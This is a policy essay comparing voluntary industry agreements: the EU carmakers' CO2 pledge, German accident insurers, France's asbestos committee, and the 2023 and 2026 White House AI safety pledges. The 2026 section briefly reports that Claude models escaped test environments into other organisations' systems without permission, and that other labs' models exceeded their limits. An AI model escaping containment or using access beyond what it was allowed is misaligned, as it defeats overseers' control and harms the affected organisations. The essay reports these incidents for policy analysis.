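ACEA promised an average of 140 g by 2008 across all the new cars its members sold in the EU, in a text annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). Some members would put models of 120 g or less on sale by 2000. For 2003 ACEA gave an "estimated target range" of 165 to 170 g, which it said was not a commitment of any sort. It would also review that year whether it could move further towards 120 g by 2012.

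ACEA attached several conditions to its promise. Oil companies had to supply fuel clean enough for the new engines, carmakers outside ACEA had to make equivalent efforts, and nothing should hamper the spread of direct-injection petrol and diesel engines. ACEA also assumed that the promise, as long as the industry kept it, was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for any new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. If the agreement hurt jobs or competitiveness, the two sides would review and adjust it.

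The Commission accepted these assumptions as reasonable but kept its right to propose legislation. It said it would consider a binding law if ACEA missed the 2003 range or failed to honour its commitments.

ACEA and the Commission would monitor progress together, and the official reports would not give results for individual companies. Environmental groups had no part in the monitoring, and Milor notes that the Commission never consulted their experts during the talks either. The Parliament had no vote because the deal was not a law. So no third party in the talks could act as a check, although the firms' fear of the Parliament partly served as one.

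The Commission then turned to the Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations, JAMA and KAMA. Both preferred a 25 per cent cut, which would have left them at about 147 or 148 g because their cars started from a higher average. The Commission insisted on 140 g and, in Milor's account, told the Koreans that they had no choice but to "volunteer". Both associations promised 140 g by 2009.

### Why each carmaker could wait for the others

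The promise bound ACEA as a whole, and no member had a target of its own. If a company with a tenth of the sales cut its own average by 10 g, it would pay the full cost but lower the common figure by only 1 g. If the group failed, the resulting law would apply to every company, including those that had tried.

Carmakers also had a reason not to cut emissions too quickly, because a firm that did might have been setting its own future limit. Milor quotes PSA papers in which the firms worried that company-level data would help the Commission write a directive with separate limits for each type of car, based on the best performers.

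The members could have divided the target among themselves, as their chief executives had secretly done for the 155 g offer. That agreement set 150 g for the mass-market firms and a 15 per cent cut for Porsche, Daimler-Benz, Volvo and BMW. The members did not divide the 140 g target. The Commission's competition department had said that such sharing was illegal, and the mass-market firms refused to go below 140 g to make up for the makers of heavier cars. If the mass-market firms stopped at 140 g and the others stayed above it, the average could not reach 140 g.

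ACEA also had much less control over its members than the Swedish employers' federation had over its own. The carmakers had agreed only to "make every endeavour", and the agreement set no penalty for a member that did little. Outsiders could not easily tell which members were doing little. Transport & Environment, a campaign group in Brussels, first published figures for each carmaker in 2006, eight years into the agreement.

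### The results

The averages up to 2007 come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) and cover petrol and diesel cars in the fifteen countries that were EU members before 2004. The 2008 averages come from the Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) and cover more countries and all fuels. They also leave out a correction for a change in the test, and including it would lower them by about 1 g.

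| Year | ACEA (g/km) | JAMA (g/km) | KAMA (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 196 | 197 |
| 1996 | 183 | 193 | 199 |
| 1997 | 180 | 188 | 203 |
| 1998 | 178 | 189 | 202 |
| 1999 | 174 | 187 | 194 |
| 2000 | 169 | 183 | 191 |
| 2001 | 165 | 178 | 187 |
| 2002 | 165 | 174 | 183 |
| 2003 | 163 | 172 | 179 |
| 2004 | 161 | 170 | 168 |
| 2005 | 160 | 167 | 167 |
| 2006 | 160 | 162 | 165 |
| 2007 | 157 | 159 | 162 |
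| 2008 | 153.3 | 154.8 | 150.8 |

ACEA missed its target by about 13 g/km. It cut the average emissions of its new cars by about 32 g/km, roughly 70 per cent of the 45 g/km it had promised. JAMA and KAMA had another year to meet their targets, but new cars across the whole market still averaged 145.7 g/km in 2009, above the 140 g/km target.

ACEA's average fell by 20 g in the six years to 2001 but by only 8 g in the next six. The 2003 checkpoint was too easy to reveal the slowdown. It was set at a cut of 9 to 11 per cent over the first eight years, which left about 15 points for the last five. ACEA was well within that range by 2001, so the clause about considering a law never applied, even though ACEA was increasingly unlikely to meet the final target.

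In its report on 2004, the European Commission called the growing gap "a cause of concern". By then ACEA needed to cut emissions by more than 3 per cent a year, about twice its average pace up to that point. In Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, an unnamed EU source said that people in the Commission generally knew the industry would miss its target but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The source expected emissions of 145 to 148 g/km, but the actual figure was higher.

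Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than similar petrol cars, and their share of ACEA's sales rose from 24 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 2007. This shift accounts for only about 3 g of the 28 g fall in ACEA's average, and the rest came from improvements within each type. If the diesel share had stayed at its 1995 level, and petrol and diesel cars had each improved as they did, the 2007 average would have been about 160 g instead of 157 g.

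This calculation leaves out that many diesel buyers chose larger and more powerful cars, which used up much of diesel's advantage. ACEA's diesel average was 153 g in 2001 and 154 g in 2007, so diesels did not improve in the second half of the agreement. Cars in general also became about 9 per cent heavier between 1995 and 2001.

### The move to law

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits, because the EU would not reach 120 g by 2012 without them. In April 2009 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*, which set a fleet average of 130 g, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 g for 2020.

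The regulation gave each manufacturer a target that rose with the average weight of its cars. This settled by law how to divide the effort, which ACEA's members had been unable to agree on, and it was generous to the makers of heavy cars. Manufacturers could still combine their results by forming a pool, but they had to name a member to pay any penalty and allow other manufacturers to join. Each year the Commission would publish every manufacturer's target and result.

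Until 2018, a manufacturer that exceeded its target would pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019, every gram over the target would cost €95. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 at 5 g over its target would owe €235 million. The law did not punish anyone for missing the 2008 promise, and it gave the industry until 2015 to reach a level only 10 g below the promised one.

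Emissions fell faster once the law was coming. The average for all new cars dropped from 153.6 g in 2008 to 145.7 g in 2009, and the European Environment Agency reported 140.3 g for 2010. The market as a whole reached the old target about two years late.

Some of this was probably due to the financial crisis, which made people buy fewer and cheaper cars. But the Commission found that the average power of new cars had not changed in 2008 and that their weight had barely fallen, so buyers had not simply moved to smaller models. Transport & Environment's *Car makers’ performance makes case for van limits* reports that progress slowed sharply at Fiat and Peugeot-Citroën, which were already close to 130 g, while some firms with further to go made large cuts. A recession or a rise in fuel prices should have affected the companies more evenly. Transport & Environment had campaigned for the law and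 had an interest in crediting it, but the pattern is what one would expect if each firm was working towards its own limit. It also suggests that firms did little more than the law required.

### Test results and real driving

All these figures come from a laboratory test, and carmakers can tune cars to improve more in the test than on the road. Helmers (2019) estimated the real-world emissions of new European cars from 1995 to 2015 and found no appreciable improvement in diesels after 2001 or in petrol cars after 2012. When he included the warming effect of soot from diesels without filters, diesels were much worse than petrol cars until 2001 and about the same afterwards. Diesel technology, which ACEA had asked the Commission not to hamper, may therefore have done very little for the climate.

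Transport & Environment (2018) estimated that carbon dioxide emissions on the road fell by only about 10 per cent in the twenty years after the agreement. On the official test, average emissions fell by about 22 per cent between 1998 and 2010 alone.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions affected the law as much as the promise, because both used laboratory results. The regulation required the Commission to review the test by 2014 so that it would reflect how cars behave on the road, and a new test began to replace the old one in 2017. Penalties may have widened the gap by giving each company a stronger reason to lower its laboratory figure by the cheapest means.

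### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

The agreement's defenders can point to the early reductions and to the data it helped to produce, though the voluntary promise deserves only part of the credit for the data. Until 2001 the official reports relied on the associations' own figures. From 2002 they used government data on new registrations, and the 2009 regulation explicitly built on that system. The EU probably could not have set penalties per gram without it. The system was based on a separate law passed in 2000, and the ministers had asked for independent data as early as 1996, before the agreement.

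Emissions did fall in the early years, at least on the test. *Monitoring of ACEA Commitment on CO2 Emission Reduction from Passenger Cars*, the joint report by ACEA and the European Commission on 2001, put the cut since 1995 at 11.4 per cent. It is less clear whether the agreement caused this cut. ACEA's average fell by about 2.3 g a year between 1995 and 1998, before it signed, and by about 2.5 g a year over the following decade. The comparison is imperfect, because carmakers had made promises to several national governments before 1998 and knew that a European measure was coming. Heavier cars also made each gram harder to save. Still, the agreement produced no obvious change in the rate of reduction over its whole life.

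The timing is also suspicious. ACEA had predicted a slow start and faster progress later, because new engines take years to develop and bring to market. Instead, emissions fell quickly at first and more slowly later, which suggests that much of the early fall came from engines already in development. ACEA's average reached 169 g in 2000, the level it had offered in 1997 as an ambitious goal for 2005. The agreement may have worked very quickly, but it seems more likely that the firms had understated what they could do.

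In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 review based on new case studies, the OECD concluded that voluntary environmental agreements were often of questionable effectiveness and generally had low economic efficiency. The carmakers' agreement illustrates one cause of inefficiency, because nothing in it steered the cuts towards the firms that could make them most cheaply. Milor also cites research that found neutral or negative effects from a 2005 Canadian agreement with carmakers.

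The agreement compares better with doing nothing than with an early law, but it is unclear whether the EU could have passed one in 1998. Member states had blocked the tax proposals, and PSA's Brussels office believed that the environment department was having trouble drafting a directive. But the EU did legislate on other car pollutants that year, and the Parliament made those standards stricter. ACEA signed another voluntary agreement in 2001, on protecting pedestrians in collisions, and the EU replaced it with a directive after only two years.

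## Workplace safety run with industry: German accident insurers and the French asbestos committee

Germany's statutory accident insurers, the Berufsgenossenschaften, can fine their members, whereas the European carmakers' association had no way to punish a member that did little to cut emissions. Since 1885 German industrial firms have had to join the insurer for their trade, pay its premiums and obey its safety rules. The insurers probably prevented many serious accidents. France relied on a much looser arrangement, which covered only asbestos. From 1982 to 1995 manufacturers, unions, officials and doctors discussed the hazard in the Comité permanent amiante (CPA, permanent asbestos committee). The committee had no legal powers, and it helped to keep a known carcinogen on the market.

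### Compulsory insurance and its premiums

Under an 1871 law, an injured German factory worker could get compensation only by proving that the employer had caused the accident. Few workers could afford a long court case, and employers complained that judges awarded too much to those who won. The law of 6 July 1884 replaced these lawsuits with compulsory insurance. It was the first such law in the world, according to the *Brief History* published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. A permanently disabled worker now received about two-thirds of his last earnings whoever was at fault, but could no longer sue his employer.

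*Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) uses the regulator's archives to study how the system worked up to 1914. By then, 68 industrial insurers covered 9.2 million workers. Each insurer was a mutual association of firms in related trades. Employers paid all the premiums, as they still do, and held the votes. A firm with 1,000 insured workers had 18 times as many votes as a firm with 20. Workers' representatives did not gain half the seats on the governing bodies until 1951. The insurers come close to a textbook example of private interest government.

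Each insurer sorted its members' plants into risk classes and gave each class a risk figure based on its past accidents. In 1886 the smelting and rolling-mill insurer for Rhineland and Westphalia gave limeworks a figure of 25 and iron-bridge builders a figure of 100. It divided the year's costs among its members in proportion to each firm's wage bill multiplied by its risk figure, so a bridge builder paid four times as much as a limeworks with the same wage bill.

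This made dangerous trades pay more, but it did little to reward a careful firm, because the risk figure depended on accidents at every plant in the class. If a firm that bore a tenth of the insurer's costs had an accident costing 1,000 marks, it paid 100 marks and the other members paid 900.

Guinnane and Streb set out the problem in a simple model, in which a firm spends v(e) per worker to reduce its expected accident costs per worker by e. Each further reduction is more expensive than the last. A firm that bears all its own accident costs will keep improving safety until avoiding one more mark of those costs takes a mark of spending, so v′(e) = 1. If it shares the costs equally with the other firms in a class of n, it stops at v′(e) = 1/n. In a class of ten, it will spend no more than a tenth of a mark to avoid another mark of accident costs. If the risk figure never changes, the firm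 has no financial reason to spend anything. ACEA's members faced much the same problem with their shared emissions target.

### Pressure from the regulator

The insurers did little about this weakness until the state pushed them. The Imperial Insurance Office, which had to approve each premium scale, wanted them to divide their members into more classes so that each firm's accidents would affect its own premium more. The Rhineland-Westphalian insurer had six classes until 1900. The office asked for 26, then offered to accept 13. The insurer agreed to seven and accused the office of interfering with its right to govern itself. In 1910 it adopted 33 classes, and by then it was repeating the regulator's arguments.

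The law also let insurers give individual firms a discount or a surcharge, but they rarely did. One board told the regulator in 1914 that discounts would bring a flood of applications and only cause dissatisfaction. The insurers were run by their member firms and were evidently reluctant to tell one of them that its factory was more dangerous than the rest.

The regulator therefore relied increasingly on rules. The insurers could issue binding safety rules, such as a requirement to cover moving belts and gears, and employed their own inspectors to check that firms followed them. Fines were small, averaging about 51 marks for every million marks of wages in 1913. But the share of premium income the insurers spent on writing and enforcing rules nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914.

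### How far the insurers reduced accidents

The system's record was better than its overall accident rate suggests. That rate more than doubled after the system began, reaching 9.7 per 1,000 insured workers in 1914, but all of the growth was in minor accidents. These are the least reliable part of the statistics because a bruised worker might or might not report the injury. Serious but non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914, and the rate of fatal accidents fell slowly.

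Changes in the mix of industries explain very little of this. Guinnane and Streb recalculated the national accident rate with each insurer's share of the workforce fixed at its 1886 level, and the result was almost the same. They then compared insurers over time and estimated that having 10 per cent more risk classes reduced fatal accidents by 7.9 per cent and serious ones by 12.2 per cent, while spending 10 per cent more on enforcement reduced them by 1.5 and 1.8 per cent. The estimates for risk classes are less secure, because they rely on a statistical method that Guinnane and Streb concede is probably weak in this case. Even so, both sets of estimates suggest that the measures the regulator had been urging on unwilling insurers reduced accidents.

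According to the BDA's *Occupational health and safety and workplace health promotion*, accidents fell from nearly 103 per 1,000 full-time workers in 1970 to 23.5 in 2019, and fatal accidents fell by two-thirds. The BDA is the German employers' federation and represents the firms that pay for the system. The 1970 and 2019 rates are not comparable with the 1914 rate because they count any accident that keeps a worker off work for more than three days.

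Some of the recent fall in the accident rate came from workers moving out of factories and mines into offices. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of all workers were in industry in 1970 and a quarter in 2019, and that industrial work was three times as dangerous as other work in both years. The shift alone would have cut the accident rate by 25 per cent, but it actually fell by 77 per cent. That leaves a large improvement within industries, but the insurers were not responsible for all of it. Machines became safer and replaced people in dangerous jobs, and Germany also has state labour inspectors. The evidence from before 1914 is a better guide to what the insurers achieved.

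### Occupational disease

The German insurers have a weaker record on disease. The scheme covered only accidents until 1925, according to Country Studies' *Germany Accident Insurance*. Unions and victims' groups have long complained that the insurer that would pay the pension also decides whether work caused the disease, and that workers struggle to prove exposures from decades earlier. Until 2021, workers with certain skin, back and airway diseases had to give up the job that made them ill before the insurer would recognise their claim.

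Insurance premiums are a poor incentive to prevent diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining caused by asbestos, usually appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. A firm that exposes its workers today won't pay higher premiums as a result for decades, and by then it may have closed.

Germany banned asbestos only about three years before France. *Le bilan et les conséquences de la contamination par l'amiante*, the report of a French Senate inquiry (Dériot and Godefroy, 2005), dates the German ban to 1994, with exemptions. The French ban came into force in 1997.

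### The Comité permanent amiante

France had been slow to regulate asbestos well before the committee existed. Britain issued its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, and the United States issued its first recommended limit in 1946. In 1906, a labour inspector in Caen had reported unusually high mortality at an asbestos textile mill, but the French government set no specific limit until 1977, when it required employers to keep dust below an average of two fibres per millilitre of air over an eight-hour day.

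In 1982 Dominique Moyen, the head of INRS, France's research institute for workplace safety, returned from an asbestos conference in Montreal and proposed an informal group where everyone concerned could meet regularly. The group, known as the CPA, included asbestos manufacturers, doctors, scientists, officials from several ministries (including labour and health), and every major union confederation except Force ouvrière. The CPA and its working groups met 98 times between September 1982 and September 1995.

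The committee was based in the offices of a public relations firm, Communications économiques et sociales, which the asbestos manufacturers paid. Marcel Valtat, who ran the firm, wrote about asbestos to ministers, including the prime minister in 1989. The committee also asked INRS for money for travel and conferences.

Its doctrine of "controlled use" held that industry could go on using asbestos safely if it kept workers' exposure low enough. The idea had some logic. Jean-Luc Pasquier, the labour ministry official who attended the meetings, told the senators that governments treat most workplace carcinogens this way. He argued that a substitute may carry dangers that nobody will discover for years, and that inspectors pay less attention to a substance once the government has banned it.

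The evidence was already against the doctrine when the committee began. Researchers at the Montreal conference had presented findings that the existing exposure limits did not protect workers from cancer. Compliance with the French limit was also poor. Patrick Brochard, a doctor who sat on the committee, told the senators that dust in shipyards had reached 100 to 1,000 times the permitted level. Because the limit was an eight-hour average, it allowed short bursts of very heavy exposure, as scientists at the Jussieu campus in Paris had pointed out in 1977. Above all, the controls suited modern factories and did little for an electrician or plumber who drilled into asbestos in an existing building, often without knowing it was there.

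### How it became the state's main adviser

French ministries had very little expertise of their own on asbestos. The labour ministry had a tiny office for workplace hazards, and nobody at the health directorate was responsible for asbestos. France had no independent health agency to bring experts together. The committee gave officials a ready-made group of specialists, and the apparent agreement between unions and employers made its advice easy to accept.

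The committee used this position in 1986, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban asbestos. Its scientific group responded that the study behind the proposal was by people who were not well known and contained no new data, and recommended attacking it as pseudo-scientific. The committee decided to send its criticism to four French ministers, with copies to the officials who represented their ministries on the committee. Those officials were to make sure that the papers went through the proper channels. The ministers would thus have received an industry-backed opinion that their own staff had helped to deliver.

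In 1992 a member of parliament asked the government about its asbestos policy. The government held up the committee's work as an example and replied that the policy of controlled use did not need to change.

Former officials deny that the committee made policy. Pasquier said it never had a mandate and that the ministry took its proposals to an official council of employers and unions. Martine Aubry, who ran the ministry's labour relations department from 1984 to 1987 and later became a minister, said she first heard of the committee years afterwards. By her account, the ministry took part in 200 to 400 working groups at a time. Dériot and Godefroy accept that the committee's influence on legal texts was less direct than some critics have claimed. But these denials are not very reassuring, because if Pasquier's superiors did not know that the ministry attended the meetings, they could not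 judge the advice that came out of them.

### The end of the committee and the ban

Asbestos became a national scandal in the mid-1990s, when several cases drew wide press coverage. At the committee's meeting on 25 September 1995, the ministries and unions announced that they would no longer attend, and the committee never met again. INSERM, the national medical research institute, reviewed the evidence in 1996. A decree of 24 December 1996 banned asbestos from 1 January 1997, with temporary exemptions for uses that had no safer substitute.

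The industry had told the committee's doctors that no substitutes for asbestos existed. But France's use of it fell from about 35,000 tonnes in 1996 to 200 tonnes in 1997, and manufacturers could hardly have stopped so quickly without substitutes.

Dériot and Godefroy concluded that the committee was an industry lobby that had exploited supposed scientific uncertainties and played a "not insignificant" part in delaying the ban. They also said the state had been "anaesthetised" by the asbestos lobby. The highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had already held the state liable in 2004, because the state had no specific rules on asbestos before 1977 and those it made afterwards were late and inadequate.

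The senators' criticism of the committee is persuasive, partly because they could read its minutes. But they had no power to summon witnesses, and several important committee members refused to appear. It is also hard to say how long the committee delayed the ban. Denmark restricted most asbestos in 1980, and Italy and the Netherlands had full bans by 1993, but Belgium acted at the same time as France, and Britain did not ban it until 1999. Without the committee, France might have acted several years earlier, or it might have been about as slow as Belgium and Britain.

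The report attributed 35,000 deaths in France between 1965 and 1995 to asbestos and projected another 60,000 to 100,000 over the following 20 to 25 years. A later official estimate, from 2014, put future deaths at 50,000 to 75,000 from lung cancer and 18,000 to 25,000 from mesothelioma, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Amiante non-lieu définitif dans le dossier Eternit* (2024).

The committee cannot have caused most of these deaths. Lung cancer typically appears at least 15 years after exposure and mesothelioma later still, so nearly all the people who died before 1995, and many who died later, had breathed in the fibres before the committee first met. An earlier ban could have prevented mainly the deaths caused by exposure in the 1980s and 1990s. Mesotheliomas from those exposures would mostly appear between about 2012 and 2035.

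### The members' defence and the criminal cases

Moyen told the senators that he was deeply hurt by the suggestion that he had helped the industry, and insisted that the committee's purpose was prevention. Philippe Huré, a colleague from INRS, agreed about the purpose but said the manufacturers had gradually taken over the discussions. He said the committee shifted its attention in the late 1980s to asbestos already sprayed inside buildings. That asbestos was a real danger, but focusing on it left the manufacturers free to keep selling asbestos cement.

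Brochard said that he had been a junior doctor when his superior asked him to take part, and that the industry and its ministry had misled the doctors about substitutes. He told the inquiry that the committee should never have existed. Dériot and Godefroy were sceptical because in June 1995 he had co-signed a letter to the housing minister praising the committee's "very good work" over thirteen years. The letter may still be consistent with his account, since a doctor who believed that France could not do without asbestos would have had good reason to value anything that reduced exposure.

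Victims have also tried to hold individuals criminally responsible. In November 2012 an investigating judge placed Aubry and seven other people linked to the committee under formal investigation for involuntary homicide and injury. Aubry has always maintained that she did her best to protect workers given what was known at the time. The Paris appeal court annulled the judge's decisions against all eight in 2014, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld the annulment, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Amiante Martine Aubry mise hors de cause par la Cour de cassation* reports.

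About 1,800 victims then tried to bring 14 former officials, executives and doctors directly before a criminal court over their links to the committee. The court voided the case in May 2023 because the complaint did not connect each person's actions to particular victims, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La justice refuse la tenue d'un procès pénal réclamé par des victimes*. The victims' association said it would file again.

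Cases against companies have met a similar obstacle. Judges dropped the investigation of Eternit, once the largest French producer of asbestos cement, because they could not tell which managers had been responsible when the asbestos made each worker ill. An expert report had found that nobody could establish those dates exactly. The Cour de cassation made the judges' decision final in September 2024. At the end of that month, 33 of the 76 asbestos proceedings before the specialised courts in Paris and Marseille were still open, according to the justice ministry's answer to *Responsabilités pénales s'agissant des victimes de l'amiante*, a written question from Le Coq, a member of parliament.

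### Why the results differed

The difference between the two hazards explains part of the contrast. When a worker lost a hand in a machine, the injury was obvious that day, and the German insurer had to start paying within months. Asbestos disease would have been harder for any arrangement to handle, and the German insurers did not handle it especially well. But the two countries also organised safety very differently.

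The French asbestos committee could publish leaflets and write to ministers, but it could not inspect workshops or fine their owners. The state's labour inspectors were responsible for enforcement and did little of it. When members of parliament later asked for the inspectors' reports on one Saint-Gobain factory from 1975 to 1995, the ministry could not find any. The committee may have made this neglect easier to overlook, because it gave the impression that somebody was dealing with asbestos.

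French asbestos firms also paid little for the harm at the time. Employers funded compensation for industrial disease, but the system spread much of the cost across all of them. A victim could win more by proving "inexcusable fault", which courts rarely found until the Cour de cassation relaxed the definition in 2002. After that, employers lost nearly every case. Compensation for one fully disabled worker could cost an employer €600,000 to €700,000, and Dériot and Godefroy expected the national bill to reach €27 billion to €37 billion over twenty years. If manufacturers in the 1980s had expected to pay such sums, they would have had a strong reason to look harder for substitutes.

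German employers also shared their costs, and the 1884 law protected them from lawsuits, but they had a regulator that could check their figures. In 1909 the iron industry's insurer in south-west Germany proposed a risk figure of 23 for firms that operated steamrollers, although their accident record justified only about 15. The other members voted down the steamroller firms' objection, but the Imperial Insurance Office persuaded the insurer to reduce the figure to 16. No French ministry could have corrected the CPA in this way, because the ministries relied on the committee's own experts for scientific advice.

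The regulator published the German insurers' accident figures every year. The French committee worked in private, and its minutes became widely available only after its collapse, when Claude Got, a doctor who had reported on asbestos in 1998, put them online. The arrangement did not last long once the press took up the subject. This supports the view that secrecy had protected it, though growing medical evidence and bans in neighbouring countries also made controlled use harder to defend.

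### Why the unions' seats did not help

The unions were the only organised counterweight on the French committee, and they took part for thirteen years despite their obvious interest in keeping their members alive. Dériot and Godefroy found that unions at the time often put jobs and wages ahead of health and knew less than employers about the danger.

Employers could make that choice stark. Serge Dufour of the CGT, one of the union confederations on the committee, told the senators about a factory in Paray-le-Monial in 1977. The employer admitted that asbestos was toxic and asked the workers' representatives to decide whether to keep using it, but said he would close the plant if they voted to stop. A union in that position could press for masks and better ventilation, but it could not easily call for a ban. Controlled use gave unions a way to protect their members' health without appearing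 to threaten their jobs.

The 1977 limit further weakened the unions' opposition. In the mid-1970s they had joined the Jussieu scientists in questioning whether asbestos should be used at all. Once the limit existed, they mostly asked employers to comply with it. Henri Pézerat, one of the scientists, recalled that he and his colleagues soon felt nobody was listening.

The unions also dealt with asbestos mainly through factories whose jobs depended on it. By 2005 about 80 per cent of new mesotheliomas were among building workers, many of whom had worked for small firms and had never known they were handling asbestos. Building workers had the most to gain from a ban and little to lose, but no organisation on the committee mainly represented them.

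German workers had even less formal power when serious accidents began to fall, since only employers then had a vote in the insurers. The pressure came from a regulator that could refuse to approve a premium scale. The French unions had no comparable power, and their main leverage was the ability to leave the committee. Force ouvrière had refused to join, but its absence did not discredit the committee while the other confederations stayed. When those confederations and the ministries left in 1995, the manufacturers could no longer present the committee as a forum for agreement between workers and employers.

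## White House pledges in 2023 and 2026

AI developers have twice made safety promises at the White House, first to Joe Biden's administration in 2023 and then to Donald Trump's in September 2026. Neither set of promises included penalties or numerical targets. By contrast, German accident insurers could fine a careless firm, and European officials could at least compare the carmakers' promise with a new average every year. Biden wanted more regulation of AI than Trump does, but both obtained a short public list of things that companies say they will do.

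### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen companies on them.

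| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangers, such as help with chemical weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 3 |
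| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 |
| Provenance | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety research, privacy, child protection and internal trust and safety teams | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI | 3 |

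The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. A company that never overtook the leaders could therefore sign without having to do much. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one, so the second group of companies had commitments to meet even if they trailed the leaders. Neither version covered models already on the market.

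The government promised nothing specific in return and did not offer to hold back a law. The companies said they would keep to the list until regulations on the same issues came into force, so both sides treated it as a stopgap. The European carmakers' association had sought a larger concession when it asked the Commission to treat its promise as a full substitute for legislation. Biden's officials said they would "take decisive action" of their own, and in October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

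The threat of law then faded, as Congress passed no general statute on AI safety and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the commitments, which were meant as a stopgap, so they outlasted the binding order that had followed them. The companies had gained some standing from the arrangement, since Biden received the first seven as partners in national policy and some could present their existing practices as public commitments.

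### Scoring the sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments. They gathered documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety policies. They used an AI search tool to find more documents and reviewed these by hand. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing.

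The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The top six companies, which each scored at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded days after the first pledge. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

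The companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The other five therefore averaged only a little over 50 per cent. Weight security is important for safety because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

All these scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well could score low because it has good security reasons not to disclose how. Another could earn a point for describing a programme to catch insider threats, even if the programme caught nobody.

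Some of the zeros come from promises that fit the company's business poorly. The White House gave the same list to very different firms, including several that mostly do not develop models. Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect than OpenAI did, though the promise to protect weights still covered Meta's unreleased models.

The overall ranking also depends on how many indicators Wang and colleagues assigned to each commitment. Public reporting has seven and weight security only three. If all 30 indicators count equally, as the totals suggest, a company with thorough reports could get a respectable score without disclosing anything about security. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have an advantage because two of the information-sharing indicators cover the existence and work of a forum. The members were also the largest developers,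 with the most staff to write documents, so their high scores are weak evidence that membership improved their behavior.

The study cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because a company may have done the same things without it. The carmakers' first offer had raised the same doubt. But the scores do show that, seventeen months after the first signing, an outsider could not confirm nearly half of the promised steps from company documents. The White House had set up no way for itself or the public to check. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the companies that sign them and publicly verifiable, for example through a report from each company after six months.

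### The weeks before the 2026 accord

Companies kept making voluntary promises, including a set at the Seoul summit in 2024. The next White House pledge followed a series of accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had gone beyond their intended limits, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for slower development. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

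On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have benefited the companies by overriding state AI laws.

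By the morning of 29 September, the day of the accord, those talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. The signing came too late to have caused the stall, though the accord's promoters had been circulating the idea for several days.

The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a different bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure. This account comes from Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The objection stopped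 the bill for the time being, but the Senate did not hold a vote that would show whether a majority supported it. Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill, although he expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

The companies had even less to worry about from the House. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, appeared with Trump and the executives after their meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

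### An accord drafted by one of its signatories

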